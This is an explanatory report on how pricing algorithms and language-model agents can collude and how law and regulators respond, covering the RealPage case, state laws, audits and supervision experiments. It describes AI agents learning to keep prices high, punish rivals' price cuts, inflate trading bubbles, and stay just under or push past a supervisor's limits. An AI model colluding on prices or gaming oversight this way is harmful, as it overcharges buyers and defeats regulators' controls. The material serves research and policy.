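In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states brought a similar case over rents against RealPage, whose software Calder-Wang and Kim studied, and in January 2025 they added six large landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two violations of section 1. The landlords allegedly agreed to share confidential data through the software, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Each landlord also allegedly agreed, in its own contract with RealPage, to use software that aligned the landlords' pricing.

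Some of the alleged alignment came from "guardrails", rules that overrode the model and tended to push rents up. A limit on price changes could do this if it were stricter on cuts than on increases. Suppose the model alternately recommends raising the rent by 5% and lowering it by 5%, but a guardrail limits each cut to 2%. After ten increases and ten cuts, the rent would have risen by about 33%, whereas without the guardrail it would have fallen by about 2%.

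RealPage agreed to a settlement on November 24, 2025. Its main terms distinguish between training the models and running them:

| Part of the software | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | With narrow exceptions, RealPage may use only the property owner's own private data and public data |
| Training the models | Competitors' private data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases |
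| Local detail | Current models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state; future models trained on private data may not distinguish areas within the country |
| Accepting prices automatically | Each landlord must choose its own settings |
| Limits on price changes | Limits must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must set its own |

RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for private data and accept a monitor for three years.

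The settlement's terms deal with data sharing, but they would not stop programs from learning to coordinate without it. The Q-learners in the standard pricing game received only past prices and their own profits, and they still reached high prices. Landlords using software that fully complies with the settlement could in principle reach high rents in the same way, although apartment rents change more slowly than the prices in those simulations.

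One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department gave a "green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". RealPage maintains that its use of combined data lowered rents, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. The government received eight public comments on the settlement and stood by its terms in the Federal Register's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026). In a later proposed judgment, the Justice Department refers to the RealPage judgment as already entered.

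The Justice Department's later *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed on July 6, sets stricter data rules for Willow Bridge, one of the six landlords, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. Willow Bridge may not use any pricing product trained on other landlords' private data, however old. Its own software may not combine pricing data from different property owners, even if they are all its clients. Government investigators may also inspect the code.

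Other claims have continued separately. In June 2026 a judge approved a $7 million settlement between the landlord LivCor and nine states (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes a group of states still pursuing RealPage. Renters who sued RealPage and about 50 apartment companies will receive nearly $360 million in settlements that a federal court has approved (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). None of these settlements decides whether the software broke the law.

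### New state laws

California's AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's version of the Sherman Act. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The definition includes public data, so it is broader than the RealPage settlement.

AB 325 prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting its recommended price, but it does not make using one illegal in itself. The ban on coercion is the larger change, because it does not require a conspiracy among competitors. The law also makes it easier to start a case, since plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. This would help plaintiffs like the hotel guests, but they would still have to prove a conspiracy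 or coercion at trial.

New York's law on rent-setting software, in force since December 2025, goes further for one industry. It covers software that collects prices or lease information from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other terms. The law treats a landlord that knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on these recommendations as having made an illegal agreement, so plaintiffs don't have to show separately that landlords agreed with each other.

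RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech by restricting even advice based on public information. A federal court has since blocked part of the law, as PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reported on November 3. Laws limited to confidential data may be easier to defend, but they would not cover software that coordinates prices using public data.

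In 2024, San Francisco became the first city to ban rent-setting software that uses competitors' private data. Under the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in January 2025, courts would presume an agreement when competitors share sensitive data through a pricing algorithm.

These measures mostly make it easier to act against a shared service. They would still not cover two landlords whose separate programs learned to anticipate each other.

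### Powers that don't require an agreement

The FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition is broader than section 1, but courts have limited how the FTC can use it. In the early 1980s the agency ordered makers of a petrol additive to stop practices, such as announcing price increases well in advance, that each had adopted independently but that the FTC believed weakened competition. A federal appeals court overturned the order in 1984. It held that without an agreement, the FTC needs at least evidence of anticompetitive intent or the lack of a legitimate business reason. A company can usually give a legitimate reason for buying pricing software. The claim about Amazon's Project Nessie rests on the FTC Act's ban and may show whether predicting and exploiting rivals' reactions can be unfair competition.

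The European Union can also act against firms that hold a dominant position together. On September 3, 2026, the European Commission adopted new guidelines on Article 102, which prohibits abuse of dominance. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, explains how algorithms could help show "collective dominance" among firms that have made no agreement. Software can help them settle on a common price and see whether everyone keeps to it. Collective dominance also requires a credible deterrent against leaving that price, and rivals and customers must be too weak to disrupt it. The prospect of a return to ordinary competition is enough to deter firms, as in a trigger strategy.

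The guidelines suggest that algorithms can help firms settle on a price even when their costs differ. The simulation evidence is less clear. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, collusion disappeared when one firm's costs were 20% lower, although the simulated firms did not share a platform or an adviser.

Collective dominance isn't illegal in itself, and the guidelines cover only abuses that exclude competitors. They might apply if several retailers' programs learned to keep prices high and the retailers then cut off a discount newcomer's supplies, but not if the retailers only overcharged their customers. Article 102 does prohibit unfair prices, but the Commission has rarely used it against high prices alone.

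In *AI and collusion* (March 2026), the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said that sellers who exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm can break the law even if none of them sees the others' data. The CMA offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels and is screening markets for algorithmic collusion.

The CMA discusses programs that react predictably, follow price increases and punish price cuts. The ban on anticompetitive agreements covers this conduct only if it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. However, the CMA can open a market investigation, which allows it to remedy coordination without showing that the firms reached any understanding.

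British regulators used this power before pricing software was a concern. In 2014 the CMA's predecessor found that the three largest cement producers in Great Britain were coordinating. Industry data and general letters announcing price increases had made rivals more predictable, so later orders delayed publication of the data and banned the letters. The CMA could impose similar limits on software, but a market investigation is slow and does not lead to fines for past conduct, so firms would keep what they earned before it ended.

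### Intent and learning traders

Traders who learn to hold back their orders, like the speculators in Dou and colleagues' first study, raise the same question about agreement as sellers who learn to charge high prices. Pushing up a price in order to sell at the peak is covered by separate laws on market manipulation, which often depend on intent.

The US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits trades that move a share price if their purpose is to make others buy or sell. The US ban on spoofing covers orders that a trader intends to cancel before anyone can fill them. When a person designs the strategy, prosecutors can look for that intent in the design. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under the ban, after a programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that used large orders as decoys.

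A learning trader may lack the purpose that the law requires. Dou and colleagues' planning agents learned to inflate a price, let feedback traders push it higher and then sell. A person who planned those trades would have that purpose, but a firm that only told its software to maximise profit might not know about the plan until it had worked.

A 2020 contract case in Singapore, *Quoine v B2C2*, shows how courts deal with simpler programs. After a technical failure, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the seller knew that the buyers had made a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. This approach was reasonable because the program always followed its written instructions, but it would be much less useful for a strategy that the programmer never wrote or expected.

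A firm has a weaker excuse once it has seen what its software does. Most American appeals courts accept recklessness as well as intent in securities-fraud cases, so a firm that kept running the program after several such bubbles would be easier to hold responsible.

European law depends less on intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 covers trades that are likely to give misleading signals or produce an artificial price, unless the trader had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice. To impose penalties under the regulation, regulators must show that the trades were likely to have one of these effects, but they don't have to prove intent. The EU's criminal rules do require intent. An artificial price is easy to identify in a simulation, where the asset's value is known, but much harder in a real market.

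### Whether the agreement test is enough

Those who think current law is adequate can point to the shared-software cases. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), US agencies have argued that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm even if their final prices differ. In the agencies' view, it can be enough that a software company proposes acting together and competitors sign up, even if they never agree directly with each other.

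The Third Circuit quotes an argument that Maureen Ohlhausen made in 2017 as acting head of the FTC. She argued that if "a guy named Bob" may not collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and tell each what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. This is a good test for a shared pricing service, but it doesn't help when each firm has its own program and no intermediary connects them.

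The argument against changing the law on separate programs is that people may lawfully do the same thing. Any firm that watches its rivals takes their reactions into account, so a broad ban could punish ordinary competition. The International Center for Law & Economics asked the court in *Cornish-Adebiyi* whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same formulas in a spreadsheet. The court answered that the hotels had allegedly done much more. There is also too little evidence from real markets to show that independently learned collusion is common.

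Harrington believes that the agreement test fails for autonomous agents. In the story of the two booksellers, neither manager knows that the other uses learning software, so they have no common understanding, and the programs cannot have one because they have no minds. Harrington explains that courts look for signs that managers have talked because nobody can observe the strategy in a manager's head. An investigator can, however, test a program's strategy directly because it is in the code.

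This also weakens Turner's objection, since a court can order a firm to change its software more easily than it can order a manager not to think about rivals. But testing a strategy is harder than Harrington's argument implies. Researchers with full access to trained Q-learners still disagreed about whether the agents were punishing each other, so any rule against particular strategies would depend on better tests.

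Language models make intent and agreement harder to find because an innocent instruction can affect coordination. Two engineers writing in Tech Policy Press had pairs of Gemini agents choose how much of two products to supply. Agents given instructions about efficiency divided the products between them after two rounds, while agents given instructions about dominating the competition had only partly specialised after five. A firm that wrote "optimise efficiency" would have left no sign of a conspiracy. But the engineers ran each version for only ten rounds, so their results are weak evidence that efficiency wording causes collusion.

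Much of the disagreement depends on how often software will coordinate by itself. Tolerating tacit collusion costs buyers little if it is rare and unstable. The Third Circuit notes that sellers without an agreement have traditionally had to rely on uncertain signals, which makes coordination difficult. If learning programs overcame that difficulty in many markets, tolerating tacit collusion would cost buyers far more. The judges said they did not disagree with researchers who warn that existing law may be unprepared for future technology.

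### Which situations each rule covers

| Rule | Sellers share a pricing service | Separate programs learn to coordinate | One firm exploits a predictable rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Yes, if the sellers agreed; knowingly pooling private data can help prove it | No | No |
| EU Article 101 | Yes, if they coordinate or exchange sensitive information through it | No, unless there is contact | No |
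| RealPage settlement | Yes, for RealPage's rent software | No | No |
| California's AB 325 | Yes, with a conspiracy or coercion | No, if each seller has its own program | No |
| New York's rent law | Yes, for housing, but a court has blocked part of it | No | No |
| FTC Act | Yes | Perhaps, with evidence of intent or no legitimate reason | Perhaps; the Amazon case may decide |
| EU Article 102 guidelines | Only if the sellers are collectively dominant and exclude competitors | Only if the sellers are collectively dominant and exclude competitors | Only if the firm is dominant and excludes competitors |
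| UK market investigations | Yes, but without fines for past conduct | Yes, but without fines for past conduct | Yes, if it harms competition in the market, but without fines |
| US manipulation law (trading only) | Usually only with intent | Usually only with intent | Usually only with intent |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation (trading only) | Yes, if trades mislead others or create an artificial price | Yes, if trades mislead others or create an artificial price | Yes, if trades mislead others or create an artificial price |

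## Proposed tests and remedies, and how well they work

Most competition law doesn't apply when separate programs learn to coordinate, because nobody has agreed to anything. Economists and computer scientists have therefore proposed tests of each seller's conduct or software that don't require proof of an agreement, and changes to the market that would make coordination less profitable.

### Auditing a seller's own sales

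Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing each seller for swap regret, the extra profit it could have made by replacing some of its prices with better ones. In the standard pricing game, two sellers charging the monopoly price each earn 0.337 per round. Either could earn 0.412 by undercutting the other, so each has a regret of about 0.074. Sellers charging the competitive price have no regret, and if every seller's regret shrinks to zero, average prices must become competitive.

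For each round, the auditor needs the seller's price, the seller's sales, and the probabilities with which the software chose among its possible prices. The auditor doesn't need to see the software or the other sellers' data. Random choices work like an experiment. If the software picks 1.70 in a random 5% of rounds, sales in those rounds indicate how much the seller would have sold at 1.70 in the other rounds.

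In the original audit, the software had to have some chance of choosing every price in every round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) drop this requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. If a seller never tried a price, their auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the data, which puts the burden of proof on the seller. A seller that never experiments could therefore fail even if it is perfectly competitive. If it always charges 1.47 in the standard game, for example, the auditor can't rule out that a price of 1.46 would have won every customer and earned 0.46 per round instead of 0.22.

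The audit protects buyers only if every seller has to pass it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that a seller using a fixed distribution of prices can keep prices high against a no-swap-regret learner. The learner would pass the audit, but the other seller would fail by a wide margin because it keeps forgoing large gains from undercutting. Hartline and colleagues point out that a compulsory audit would catch that seller, but a voluntary certificate would not.

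Requiring every seller to pass an audit of ordinary regret would not be enough to prevent high prices. Hartline and colleagues constructed a market in which one seller manipulates a mean-based learner into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers finish with almost no ordinary regret, so both would pass.

The auditor also needs to know the seller's costs, since a high price can be competitive for a seller with high costs. When Hartline and colleagues tested Q-learners that had settled on supracompetitive prices, the Q-learners failed the audit if the auditor had a narrow, accurate range of possible costs, but passed if the range extended far above their true cost. In the standard game, where the seller's cost is 1, a cost of 1.53 would make the monopoly price the best reply to a rival charging the same price. A cost of 1.35 would do the same for a price of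 1.78, which is typical of trained Q-learners. Regulators could make software companies log the costs that their customers enter, but they would still have to check whether those costs were reasonable.

The theory also requires a lot of data, so the audit best suits busy online markets. Sellers that simply optimise badly would fail the audit, but Hartline and colleagues accept this because good algorithms are readily available.

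Chassang and Ortner (2023) propose building the test into the software. Each seller would run its pricing algorithm inside a "pricing wrapper", a monitoring program that keeps regret low whatever the algorithm does. This, too, guarantees competitive prices only if all sellers use it.

### Testing the software

An audit of sales data covers what happened, which may not show how the software would behave at other times. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. The seller passes the audit if the toss selects the competitive one. A regulator has to run the software to find out what it would do in other situations.

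*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices alone can't show whether a language-model seller would punish a rival for undercutting. The experiments on frozen Q-learners showed that one forced price cut isn't enough to find out.

Den Boer and colleagues concluded that a proper test would have to check every alternative plan a seller could follow. They did this for a game with two prices, but with 15 prices and 225 situations there are more than 10^264 possible plans, too many to list.

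If the rival's policy is frozen, however, a regulator can find the best plan without listing every plan. Dynamic programming calculates the value of each price in each of the 225 situations from the values of the situations that would follow, and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used this method on their trained Q-learners. They also wrote two punishment rules by hand, which regulators could use to check such a test, since a good test should identify both.

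The exact calculation isn't practical for language models because their situation includes a long written history. A regulator could train another agent to exploit the model, but even if that agent found no profitable plan, one might still exist.

Pairing agents with new partners is also more useful as a test than as a remedy, because re-matched Q-learners can learn to coordinate again within tens of thousands of rounds. If agents set a price every 15 minutes, 35,000 rounds take about a year.

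Reading an agent's reasoning is easier than testing its behavior but less informative. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares the reasoning pricing agents wrote with what influenced their prices. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's written reasoning matched its behavior better than any other model's, yet it still charged prices above the competitive level. An agent can describe its reasons accurately without writing anything that looks like collusion.

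### Prohibiting certain pricing rules

Harrington proposes making some pricing algorithms illegal even if no one has agreed to use them. Investigators could read the code or test it with artificial inputs. Hartline and colleagues describe two ways to apply such a ban uniformly. Sellers could submit a computer-checkable proof that their software meets a published specification, or upload the software to a government site that would run the same tests on every seller's software.

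Choosing which properties to prohibit is difficult. For example, a regulator could ban software that responds to a rival's price cut by charging less than the price that would be most profitable in the short term. This would catch harsh punishments, but Brown and MacKay's fast seller would pass because it threatens to charge exactly the most profitable short-term price. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents would probably pass too, because they responded to price cuts less strongly than ordinary competitors would.

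A ban on all reactions to rivals would still allow the fixed price distribution that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied. They also object that software has to react to changing market conditions. Harrington's proposal would work better against rules that people write, such as a trigger strategy programmed into a repricing tool.

### Limiting when sellers change prices

In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein suggest requiring all sellers in an affected market to set prices at the same time, perhaps once a day or once a week, to remove the advantage of reacting faster than a rival. In Brown and MacKay's example, this would stop the fast seller from coercing its rival, and prices would fall from around 2 to between 1.00 and 1.14. Regulators would need to check only the timing of price changes, which is much easier than analysing software.

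The rule would do less against tacit collusion between patient sellers. At an interest rate of 5% a year, sellers that set prices once a day have a discount factor of about 0.9999. In the standard game, a trigger strategy fails when the discount factor falls to 0.39, and each price would have to last about 19 years to bring it that low. However, MacKay and Weinstein argue that slower pricing would force sellers to punish with large, distinct price cuts that regulators could notice.

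Slower pricing would also slow learning from live sales. At one price a day, Q-learners would take more than 2,300 years to complete the 850,000 rounds they typically need. But Fish and colleagues' language models reached high prices within 300 rounds, which would take ten months at that pace. Firms can also train other software in simulations.

Three petrol markets have had rules of this kind:

| Place | Rule | Effect on prices or margins |
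|---|---|---|
| Austria | Since 2011, stations may raise prices only at noon but may cut them at any time | One study found lower prices; others found no clear effect |
| Western Australia | Stations announce the next day's price by 2 p.m. and keep it for 24 hours | One study found no significant effect; another found substantially higher margins |
| Germany | Since April 2026, stations may raise prices only at noon but may cut them at any time | Higher petrol margins at first; no clear effect for diesel |

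*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins at about 15,000 German stations in the two weeks before and after the rule took effect. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. The rule replaced seven or eight daily price cycles with one, which made it easier for drivers to find the cheapest time, late morning.

The estimate is uncertain because the rule applied everywhere at once, leaving no stations for comparison, and because the Iran war was disrupting fuel markets. The effect faded during the two weeks. A later government evaluation found that prices had become steadier but probably no lower, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that the upper house of Germany's parliament was considering the rule's future by September. The German cartel office has recorded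 many apparent violations, according to Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel*.

The German rule is only a partial test of MacKay and Weinstein's proposal, because stations can still match a price cut within minutes. A station therefore gains little by undercutting its rivals, and noon is an obvious time for all stations to raise prices together. Western Australia's rule is closer to the proposal because every price lasts a full day, but the evidence there is mixed.

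MacKay and Weinstein also consider banning software from using rivals' prices, though sellers could still react to demand, stock levels and the season. The ban would remove the reactions that support coercion and punishment, but regulators would have to inspect the software, and some sellers might charge more if they couldn't see cheaper offers. Evidence from earlier studies is mixed. Bichler and colleagues' language-model agents charged less when they couldn't see a rival's price, but petrol margins in Australia rose after one retailer lost access to its rivals' data.

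### Steering customers to cheaper sellers

An online marketplace can make price cuts more rewarding by showing cheaper sellers to more customers. Suppose the marketplace in the standard game shows only the cheaper product and alternates between the two when prices are equal. A slight undercut then wins every customer, so competition pushes the price down to cost. Buyers lose some choice, but their surplus rises from 0.72 per round under ordinary competition to 1.00.

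Patient sellers could still avoid competing. If both charged 1.80 and took turns in the only visible position, each would earn an average of 0.28 per round. Undercutting would earn a seller 0.55 once, then nothing if the other retaliated forever. A trigger strategy would therefore prevent undercutting at any discount factor above 0.5, compared with 0.39 without steering. Buyers would get a surplus of 0.29, compared with 0.33 when two visible sellers charge the monopoly price.

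In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied such steering rules in theory and in simulations with Q-learners. They found that steering can help buyers even when sellers collude, but that the rules may need to depend on past behavior and treat sellers unequally. For example, a rule could let a seller that had cut its price keep some of its advantage in later rounds, which makes it harder for sellers to take turns and share the profit. A marketplace that earns more when prices are high might not want to adopt such a rule.

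Governments can steer customers too. Austria publishes the prices of only the cheaper half of petrol stations, so stations have to compete to appear on the list. Germany copied Austria's noon rule but still publishes every price, which might help explain why Austria's results look better than Germany's. Justus Haucap, who worked on the German study, has recommended to the German parliament that price-comparison services publish only the lowest prices. He cites a study that found this intensifies competition.

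### Halting runaway markets

A trading halt suspends trading after a sharp price move, which gives people time to judge whether the new price makes sense. In the 2010 Flash Crash, futures prices stopped falling after a five-second pause. But a halt doesn't change how strongly traders react to each other, so the same feedback can resume afterwards if no new buyers arrive during the pause.

Traders may also anticipate the halt. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its share markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the markets on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. One explanation is that investors rushed to sell before trading stopped.

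Halts are less suited to the planned bubbles in Dou and colleagues' simulations, because the speculators could spread out their purchases to keep every price move below the limit.

MacKay and Weinstein describe another proposal, replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short time and treat them as if they had arrived together. Being slightly faster would then matter less, so traders would have to compete on price. But a program that sells regardless of price, like the mutual fund company's program in the Flash Crash, could keep selling in every auction.

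### Instructing and supervising language models

The easiest remedy for language-model agents would be to tell them not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with outside enforcement. It used Lin and colleagues' market, in which two firms can collude by dividing two products between them. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against copies of themselves and against each other, with 90 runs under each of three conditions.

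In the first condition, the agents were instructed only to maximize profit. In the second, their instructions also included a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a separate program monitored prices and quantities for signs that the firms were dividing the market. It could warn, then fine, and finally suspend a firm, and it sent each agent an update on its firm's status every round. Firms that changed their behavior could return to good standing.

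| Condition | Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban | No reliable improvement | No reliable improvement |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.8 | 5.6% |

The penalties work if the expected loss from being caught is at least as large as the gain from colluding. With the demand and costs that Lin and colleagues used, each firm earns about 1,444 per round under competition and 1,800 if each supplies only its cheaper product. If the program catches a firm in a quarter of rounds, the penalty has to be at least 1,422. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalties and how much from the regular notices.

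Another limitation is that the collusion score measures how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, but not how high prices are. If both firms supplied 30 units of each product, the score would be zero, yet the price would be 70, the same as when they divide the market completely, compared with about 63 under competition. Each firm would earn 1,500, also more than under competition. The lower scores show that the agents divided the market less, but the agents could still have kept prices high in other ways.

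Anto and Vazquez (2026), in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, tested three kinds of supervision in a two-seller pricing game. The supervisor could record what the agent did, ask it once to revise its price, or veto the price. The best method depended on the model:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The veto brought its price to the competitive level |
| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | Revision brought its price below the competitive level |
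| GPT-5.4 mini | Its price stayed above the competitive level under all three methods |

The agents' notes suggest that they understood the price limit differently. GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a barrier and priced just under it, while DeepSeek treated it as a target to go beyond. Claude described the change in its notes as something it had discovered about the market. A firm that switched models might therefore need a different kind of supervision. The supervisor would also need a good estimate of the competitive price, since a limit set too high would let an agent like GPT-5.4 mini keep overcharging.

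Anto and Vazquez also compared the agents' private notes, public justifications and a structured form on which they disclosed their strategy. The form was the clearest of the three, but none reliably showed how an agent understood the rule.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy may fail because it addresses the wrong cause:

| Cause | Most relevant remedies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
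| Punishment of price cuts | Bans on retaliatory rules; steering that rewards price cuts | Ordinary competitive replies can also deter undercutting |
| Shared models | Different models; less uniform recommendations | Mixed models can still keep prices high |
| Untested beliefs | Audits that encourage sellers to try other prices | A short test may miss the long-run effect of a price cut |
| Speed | Simultaneous pricing; batch auctions | Patient sellers can still coordinate |
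| Feedback trading | Trading halts | Feedback can resume, and slow bubbles may avoid the limit |

The swap-regret audit is the most general of the pricing remedies, because it measures missed profit whatever the cause. It would also encourage sellers to vary their prices, and some might then discover that undercutting is profitable. But regulators would need reliable cost data and the power to audit every seller.

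Requiring competitors to use different models looks less promising, because mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion in the experiments by Lee and by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Cao and Hu's model suggests that the provider of a shared model could instead vary its recommendations more between sellers, though customers might object to less consistent advice.

Holding firms liable for high prices is also complicated in mixed markets, because penalizing only the seller that led the increase, such as Gemini in Lee's experiment, would miss the sellers that gained most.

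Reducing feedback trading, for example by getting AI traders to rely more on an asset's underlying value, might work better against planned bubbles than a trading halt.
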